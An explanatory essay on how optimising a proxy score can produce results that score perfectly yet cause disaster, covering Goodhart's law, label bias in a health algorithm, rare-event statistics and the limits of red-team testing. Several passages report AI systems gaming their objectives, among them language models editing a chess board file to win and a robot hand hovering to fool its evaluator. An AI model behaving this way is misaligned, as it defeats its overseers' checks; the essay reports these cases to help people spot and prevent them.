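# How an optimiser's answer can be flawless by its own measure and disastrous in practice

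## What it means for an answer to be flawless by its own measure and disastrous in fact

An optimiser is any process that searches possible answers, designs or policies for the one with the highest score. Examples include a program that picks routes for delivery vans and the training of a language model, which repeatedly adjusts the model to raise a score. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the people responsible actually want, including what they never wrote down. What they want is the true objective, and the measurable score they give the optimiser in its place is the proxy objective, or proxy. An answer can do superbly on the proxy and terribly on the true objective, and it will still pass every check based on the proxy.

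People use proxies because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Some proxies are formulas written by engineers, and some are automatic checkers, such as software tests. Others are reward models, which are trained on human judgements to produce a score. Even a plain written request is a proxy, according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), because it conveys only part of what the user has in mind. It leaves out, for instance, the options that the user has already rejected and why. A system can follow such a request literally and still violate the user's intention.

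A system that learns also depends on its training distribution, which is the range of situations in its training data and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the system meets in use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned its job before the Covid-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurant tables during it. The example also involves the stakes, meaning how large the loss from a wrong answer is and whether anyone can undo it. An unwanted booking does little harm in an ordinary year, but during a pandemic it may damage someone's health, and nothing in the assistant's earlier data would have shown the difference.

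### Two switches and four outcomes

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) contains the smallest worked example of the failure. Two trains approach a junction where a software agent controls one switch for each train. Each switch either sends its train straight on or makes it turn. A needless turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they collide. The table gives the value of each outcome to the humans and to the agent, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome imaginable) to 1 (the best).

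| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains run straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The human column is the true objective, and the agent's column is the proxy. They agree exactly on three of the four rows, so an examiner who checked only the agent's ratings for those three would find no errors. But the agent's job is to bring about the best outcome, and the collision has the highest rating in its column. A better search wouldn't find a higher-rated answer, because the collision's rating of 1.0 is already the top of the scale.

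In this model, the developers accept an agent if its values differ from theirs in no more than a fixed share of states. This agent passes if that share is a quarter or more. A stricter limit would exclude it, but only because the junction is so small. Ten such switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent that misjudged only one setting would pass even if the limit were 0.1 per cent. Cross and colleagues prove that such agents can exist under quite strict tests, but not how often training would produce one.

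### Three conditions that have to hold together

For an answer to be flawless by its own measure and disastrous in fact, the proxy must rank outcomes differently from the true objective. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true value of an output minus its proxy value. At the junction, the gap is zero for three outcomes and −1 for the collision. A gap alone does no harm, because the proxy can misjudge an outcome's value and still rank it correctly. If the agent had valued the collision at 0.3, that value would still have been wrong, but the collision would have ranked last and the trains would have run straight. Wang and colleagues therefore speak of misspecification only where the proxy fails to preserve the true order of preference.

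The data must also fail to reveal the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they consider. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true objective across the situations that some ordinary behaviour, the "base policy", visits. In the paper's traffic simulator, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive as usual. The definition lets a proxy and the true objective differ by any amount in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely or never reaches.

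The junction shows that the rarer a disaster is in the records, the better the proxy looks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the collision makes up one record in a hundred and that the other three outcomes are equally common. The correlation between the two columns is then 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and most people would be happy with such a proxy. If all four outcomes were equally common, the same two columns would have a correlation of −0.13, and nobody would accept the agent's column as a proxy.

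Finally, the search must be strong enough to reach that outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a simple model, the Boltzmann optimiser, for which we can calculate this. It takes the chance of each outcome before any optimisation, multiplies it by *e* raised to the power of *k* times the agent's value for that outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number *k* is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly the search favours high scores. The chances stay the same when *k* is zero, and nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring outcome as *k* grows. Starting from the invented records above, the formula gives the following results.

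| Optimisation pressure (*k*) | Chance of collision | Average agent's value | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent's average improves in every row. The human average also improves at first, because moderate pressure mostly removes needless turns, but then it collapses. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to Wang and colleagues, a high score from a trained evaluator goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the system's outputs into regions that the evaluator's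 own training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same threshold. They need some threshold because a proxy that yields mediocre results has not obviously failed. By this one, the second row of the table (*k* = 10) is a success, with a score of 0.81 against a starting 0.66, but it has nearly seven times as many collisions. The average hides them because a collision scores 0.9 less than a smooth passage and a needless turn by train 1 scores 0.5 less, so avoiding two such turns more than makes up for a crash, an exchange no railway would accept. The seriousness of failures therefore needs to be checked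 separately, even when somebody has written down a "true" objective and the average on it is rising.

### Errors, mistakes and misuse

Most bad answers from machines also score badly by the system's own measure. In the 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and anyone watching the score would have noticed. When an answer is flawless by its own measure, the score gives no such warning, and the competence behind the answer can make it worse than random behaviour would be.

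Misuse is different again, because a person wants the harm. A saboteur who orders the agent to set both switches to turn gets what he asked for, and the remedy is to control who may give orders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, and from mistakes, in which the system does not know that harm will follow. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake when it overloads a line and burns it out, unaware that the line needed maintenance.

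Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to cover any reason for the harmful output that is present in the system or its training process, whether or not the system could state it. An agent that values a collision at 1.0 has such a reason in its values, so the junction is a case of misalignment. The grid agent made a mistake because it lacked a fact about the world, but its answer may also have been perfect by its own measure, if the score counted only the power delivered. A flawless and disastrous answer can therefore come from either misalignment or a mistake, and someone judging one should not assume that the system in some sense knew better. Shah and colleagues think it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would cause harm on the scale of humanity, given ordinary safety engineering. The exceptions they find most plausible are research into new technologies whose dangers nobody has understood,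 and military uses, where the stakes are extreme and competition pushes people to deploy anyway.

### A wrong score or a wrong goal

The table for the junction does not show where the values in the agent's column came from. The model of Cross and colleagues does not explain this either, since it starts from the values the agent has after training. The agent could have arrived at them in two main ways.

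In specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, the score is already wrong during training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. The learning algorithm worked correctly; the fault was in the task people had set it. The paper adds that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one stays closer to what the designer meant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, points out that this requires no malice in the machine, only a measured objective that leaves something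 out.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from a correct score. More than one goal fits the feedback it receives in training, and the difference shows only in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, which had amounted to much the same thing in training. Shah and colleagues use three objectives to distinguish this failure from specification gaming. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is the score they build, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

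Either explanation could fit the junction. Perhaps the engineers started from a full score of 1 and subtracted something for each minute of delay recorded on arrival. A smooth passage would then lose a little and a needless turn would lose more, but two trains that collided would never arrive, so they would have no recorded delay and keep the full score. Or perhaps the engineers' formula correctly gave a collision zero, but no collision occurred in training, and the agent learned a goal that matched the score in every other case. One can tell which happened by applying the formula to the disastrous outcome. If the result is high, the formula is at fault. A low result means the problem is probably the learned goal, and "flawless by its own measure" then needs a qualification. The system passed its checks in training and now does very well at the goal it learned, but its official score is poor.

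Researchers don't always distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues list it among that term's synonyms and close relatives. The distinction matters in practice because goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the score is correct, and rewriting the score then fixes nothing. The two can also occur together, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that either one is enough to produce a system with the wrong aims.

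### The order in which to judge an answer

Someone deciding whether to act on such an answer can start by checking whether the score ranks any terrible outcome above a good one. People wrote or chose the score, so it can usually be inspected. If it might rank outcomes this way, the next step is to check whether the training data includes rare and severe outcomes, and whether it records the harm they cause. The person then needs to know how many candidates the system compared and how far the winner lies from anything in the data. Even if the score looks sound, they also have to test which goal the system learned, using situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. The last check is whether the system recognises real stakes and acts differently when it does. They need all of these results to know what to repair in the objective and the data, and how tightly to limit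 the search. They can then decide whether to act, and the worse and less reversible the possible loss, the more the checks have to establish first.

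## Compare what the system is scored on with what matters

The comparison fits in a table with four columns: what the score measures, what people want, the cases where the two differ, and the loss in each case. Here is the table for the railway formula imagined earlier, which deducted points for recorded delay.

| What the score measures | What people want | Where they part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
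| Minutes of recorded delay | Trains that arrive on time and undamaged | Someone cancels a train, so it has no recorded delay | Annoyed passengers |
| Minutes of recorded delay | Trains that arrive on time and undamaged | Two trains collide and never arrive | Deaths, which nobody can undo |

Finding the cases where the score and the purpose differ is most of the work, because people can only list cases they have thought of. It helps to ask what could raise the score without improving anything, and what could get much worse without changing the score. The next step is to rank the cases by how much harm each would do. Any real system's score differs from its purpose in dozens of ways, and most of them do very little harm. A weak search may never reach the harmful ones, but they belong on the list anyway, because the next version of the system may search harder.

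### The score covers part of the outcome

The robot arm that flipped its Lego block was scored only on the height of one face, and the experiment was spoiled as a result. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller score would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both requirements are obvious once someone has seen the block lying upside down, but easy to miss before then.

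Another early case, from 2016, involved a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. To make learning easier, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Engineers call these extra rewards shaping rewards. Krakovna and colleagues note that they can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, designers give every position a number for how far along it is and reward only the change in that number. A boat going in circles would then lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out.

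A small reward for an intermediate step can do a lot of harm if the system can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a model in which an agent can stay at an intermediate state, which matters only as a means, or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, *M*, but commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state afterwards. The proxy wrongly gives a small reward for the intermediate state as well, so an agent that stays there averages *M*/20 per step. If *M* is 100 and the long spell lasts 1,000 steps with no reward, staying averages 5 per step, while going on to the goal averages about 0.1. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never goes on to the goal. For this reason, it is worth checking how often a system can collect each reward in its score.

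Sometimes a score misses what the evaluator can't see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using human feedback. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator. They also point out that any score is stored physically, in a computer's memory or in somebody's head, and that a system acting in the real world may be able to alter it there.

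Language models have since done something similar. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that it had told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they are, and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the board position to give themselves a winning one. They had been told to win, but not that they had to do it by playing chess.

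Designers of ordinary software make the same kind of omission. They may score a traffic system on the assumption that its routing equipment has no security holes, without ever deciding to assume this. Krakovna and colleagues think such assumptions become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

### The training label stands for something else

Many systems learn to predict a recorded quantity, called the label, and people then use the prediction as a stand-in for something they care about more. American health systems, for instance, run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the inner workings of one such algorithm. By industry estimates, tools of this kind screen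 about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later health. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

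The algorithm was fair as a forecast of spending. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted both cost as a measure and the model itself. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

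Illness leads to spending only when someone treats it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues mention likely reasons including transport problems, competing demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how ill Black patients were, so improving the forecast would not have helped.

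The people harmed were sick patients who didn't get the extra care. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients. Based on earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimate that the difference in blood pressure implies a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the difference in diabetes severity a 30 per cent difference. They also simulated removing the gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

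That simulation measures the size of the gap. In a separate test of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at identifying expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model. The models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the others' labels reasonably well. Anyone comparing only their overall performance would have had little reason to prefer one, even though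 the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled depending on the choice.

Giving a model more data can make this kind of gap worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy policing makes each offence more likely to lead to an arrest. A model given the neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more future arrests for that person, but wrongly suggests more future crime. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the label (here, arrests) in one direction and with the true outcome (crime) in the other.

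They then tried the idea on the data Obermeyer and colleagues had released, synthetic records built to resemble the real ones. Two models predicted cost, one from 150 inputs and the other from 128, with past spending and demographic details left out of the smaller model. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would go on to have at least three chronic diseases.

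If a label differs from the truth only by independent random error, extra inputs do generally help, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove. It therefore matters whether a label's errors follow a pattern, and finding out usually takes some measurements of the real quantity. A small sample may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing candidate labels and reports that 1,024 patients from the same cost-and-need case, about 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to pick out the label with the least bias.

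### The score leaves out something people value

A score can accurately measure everything it includes and still omit something that competes for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effects of such an omission. It describes the state of the world by *L* numbers, called attributes, and people would like each one to be higher. The score depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

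Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the score unchanged and free some room, which could be used to raise an attribute that is in the score. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value to them is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, representing users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers score only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still. The table shows one possible path, with an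 invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each number.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare room used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Further optimisation | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Final state | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

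The early gains are real. Because the constraint uses squares, a little more of an attribute takes up less room when the attribute is low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the gain in value per unit of room an attribute's sensitivity, which here is 1 divided by twice the attribute. Revenue's sensitivity starts at 1/6 and diversity's at 1/12, so moving room from diversity to revenue raises the total value. When both attributes reach 5, both sensitivities are 1/10 and moving more room no longer adds value, but the score still rises.

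They also prove, more alarmingly, that optimising any incomplete score pushes the value to people below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This result assumes a condition called compactness, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it captures the problem. The proviso about floors matters a great deal, because if something had kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4 in the example above, optimisation would have ended with a value of 19.7, better than at the start. Compactness also rules out any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete score can plainly do harm on such a scale too.

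Neth proposes a replacement condition that someone judging a system can use. If some attribute missing from the score is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today, then optimising the score must eventually leave people worse off than they started. The example meets this condition because its value began at 18 and cannot exceed 17.3 without any diversity, however the system divides the rest. In practice, applying the condition means looking for something outside the score whose complete loss no gain elsewhere would make up for. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department can accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless ones would make its research a success. Neither his result nor the original theorems show how soon the damage arrives.

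His other objection is that the model covers only scores that include some of the things people value and omit the rest. A score can also measure something else that correlates with what people want, as spending did with illness. Neth shows that the result about floors still holds in that case, because its proof requires only that the score rise with whatever it measures.

A score can include everything people value and still weigh it wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant's budget and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. They show that for every possible outcome in which neither figure can rise without the other falling, there is some score that rises with both figures and ranks that outcome highest. One such outcome is a restaurant that serves as many meals as it can and gives up satisfaction altogether. This proves only that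 such a score can exist, but it means that a complete list of what people value is not enough to rule one out.

### Every error carries the same price

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, is probably the most familiar score that includes everything but weighs it wrongly. It counts false alarms and missed cases equally. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a system decides which of them to flag for further tests. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm, because the patient has an unnecessary test, while a missed case does 99.

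| Policy | False alarms | Missed cases | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 990 |
| Flag 100 patients, 9 of them ill | 91 | 1 | 90.8% | 190 |
| Flag everybody | 990 | 0 | 1.0% | 990 |

Flagging nobody is the most accurate of these policies, but it finds none of the people the system exists to find. Flagging 100 patients makes more than nine times as many errors but costs less than a fifth as much.

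The right cut-off follows from comparing two expected costs. Call the cost of a false alarm *C*<sub>FP</sub> (FP for false positive) and the cost of a missed case *C*<sub>FN</sub> (FN for false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a patient is ill with probability *p*, flagging that patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, because the flag is a mistake only if the patient is well. Not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

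(1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If missing an ill patient is 99 times as bad as flagging a healthy one, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 1 per cent chance of being ill. The 100 flagged patients have a 9 per cent chance, well above the threshold, and the other 900 have a chance of about 0.11 per cent, well below it. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight, which implies a threshold of 50 per cent. No patient comes near that, so a system that maximised accuracy would flag none of them.

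The formula also shows how much the decision depends on the cost of a missed case, which people often guess. If that cost were 999 instead of 99, the threshold would drop to 0.1 per cent and even the 900 low-risk patients would be above it. Flagging everybody would then cost 990 and flagging only the 100 would cost 1,090, although the patients, the predictions and the accuracy figures would not have changed.

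The threshold only works if *p* is the probability of the outcome that matters. Using a forecast of high spending as a forecast of serious illness would repeat the hospital algorithm's error, even if the spending forecast were perfectly calibrated. The formula also adds losses together, which suits thousands of separate tests better than a single loss from which nobody recovers.

Often nobody has written down how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but one can work it out from the cut-off in use. A cut-off of *t* implies that one missed case is as bad as (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms. At a cut-off of 50 per cent the two errors count equally, and at 10 per cent a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm. A doctor may have no opinion about the right cut-off, but can usually say whether missing a cancer is only nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan.

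## Check what the training data say about rare and severe outcomes

The cut-off formula needs a probability, and most systems get it from past records. Those records can make a disaster look less likely than it is, because it is so rare that it hasn't happened yet, because people have been preventing it, or because nobody recorded the attempts that went wrong.

### The event is too rare to appear

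Suppose a company can choose between two plans. Plan A earns 1 a day. Plan B earns 2 on most days but loses 10,000 on one day in 2,000. Over 2,000 typical days, Plan B gains 3,998 and loses 10,000, a net loss of 6,002, so its true average is about −3 a day.

The company gives an optimiser a record of 1,000 days under each plan. If the days are independent, the chance that B's record contains no disastrous day is (1,999/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. The table shows possible records for B.

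| Disastrous days in B's record | Chance | B's average in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 2.0 |
| One | 30% | −8.0 |
| Two or more | 9% | −18.0 or worse |

No record of this length shows the true average of −3. In most such records, B looks twice as good as A overall and better on every day, so even the most careful analysis of the data would favour B.

Developers usually guard against mistakes by holding back some data and testing the system on it. This catches a system that has memorised the quirks of its training data, but it can't reveal an outcome missing from both sets. If the training record doesn't contain the loss, a test on another 1,000 days has only a 39 per cent chance of including it. Overall, there is a 37 per cent chance that neither record contains the loss, in which case the system passes the test despite the mistake. Some investment strategies follow the same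 pattern, earning small, steady returns for years before one loss wipes them out.

### How much a clean record proves

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple calculation to them. If an event has a rate of *r*, the chance that it doesn't occur in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

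(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* trials pass without an event, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. It comes from solving (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the rate *r*, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *r* is about −*r* when *r* is small. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that had killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper limit for such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

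For Plan B, 1,000 clean days put the upper limit at 3 days in 1,000, and at that rate B would lose about 28 a day. The clean record therefore fits any true daily average between 2 and −28. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean days, or more than 16 years.

Even that would not justify choosing B. On a normal day B earns only 1 more than A, so it is better on average only if the loss happens less often than about one day in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a loss. If the loss were 100,000 instead, it would take about 300,000 days. The worse the possible loss, the longer the loss-free record has to be, and for the worst losses nobody will ever have a long enough record.

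The rule gives a worst case rather than a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that under the rule it would take excessive amounts of data to conclude that a new medical procedure was an improvement. They suggest 2/(5*n*) as an estimate of the actual risk after *n* clean trials. For 1,000 clean days this gives 1 in 2,500, and at that rate B loses about 2 a day, so the milder estimate also favours A. But the formula gives the same answer for every event that hasn't happened in those 1,000 days, even an impossible one, so somebody still has to know from another source that a loss of 10,000 is possible.

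The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand days from one calm stretch of the economy provide much less evidence than a thousand days spread over a century. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out the effect for safety tests of language models, in which testers send a model a set of dangerous requests and count the harmful answers. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers and the prompts are independent, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174.

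But people often write many test prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. The upper limit then rises to roughly 2 per cent, although Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate.

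Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A clean result on all 520 prompts is strong evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones. A model that answered 1 per cent of independent prompts harmfully would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean result. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 95 per cent chance.

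The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator at first considers harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely, and thinks releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, the regulator should ask for about 92,000 clean prompts.

Those prompts must also resemble the ones people will send. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

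Counting events, instead of looking at averages or curves, can often reveal a missing tail. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives an example from its experiments on AI models, in which tools failed at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, a first analysis found no tool failures in any of 90 groups of trials. Each group had only 50 trials, so even at 1 in 1,000 about 95 per cent of groups should have had none. On a graph, these empty groups look the same as an effect that has really disappeared.

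All of this works only for an event that somebody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to bound the chance that a system's next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 500 test runs have produced five kinds of failure that occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next run is 5/500, or 1 per cent.

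This estimate would be zero for Plan B, whose record contains no failures. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit, which stays valid even if developers check it after every run and stop testing once it is low enough. With an ordinary limit, they could stop on a lucky streak. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their method gave tighter limits than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checking. However, it counts each new kind of failure equally, however severe the harm, so even a low limit may be too high for something like B's disastrous day.

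### Past protection hid the danger

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large health-care project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

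Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without that treatment, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low death rate would have denied them the care that kept the rate low.

Collecting more records would not have solved this. The records show how often asthma patients die when hospitals treat them in the usual way, but the decision depends on how often they would die if the hospital sent them home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent die with the usual treatment and 25 per cent would die if sent home, and that every asthma patient in the records had intensive care. Records of 100 such patients would give an estimate of about 5 per cent, give or take 4 percentage points. Records of a million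 would give 5 per cent, give or take 0.04 points. The extra data would make the estimate of the first rate more precise but reveal nothing about the second. With Plan B, by contrast, a long enough record would reveal the loss.

A held-out test doesn't help either, because its asthma patients received the same intensive care. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would score worse on them. Adding each patient's treatment to the data could help, but only if some asthma patients had gone without intensive care and were otherwise similar to those who received it. Doctors are more likely to send home the patients who look least ill, so their death rate would probably be too low as well. A fair comparison would require withholding care at random, and Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical.

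The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight people can read and change. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

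For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the original data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model was at least as accurate as the other methods they compared, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two problems that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more care.

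In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors on the project explained the rule by saying that most asthma patients had "probably" gone straight into hospital, possibly to intensive care. They thought these patients probably also sought help sooner, because they pay more attention to their breathing. The doctors were relying on experience and had not measured how much each cause contributed. Nobody used the networks to decide patients' treatment, so nobody knows how many patients they would have harmed.

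Caruana also says that the learned pattern is right for some purposes. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should use it, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The pattern becomes dangerous when someone uses the forecast to decide who gets that care.

The warning sign in this case was a known danger that appeared to protect people. When a model shows this pattern, it helps to ask specialists what they do differently in those cases. Sometimes precautions work so well that the records contain no harm at all. For example, a railway junction may have no collisions because mechanical locks prevent both switches from turning at once. An agent trained on those records and then given control of the switches without the locks would have had no examples of collisions to learn from.

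### The record contains only successes

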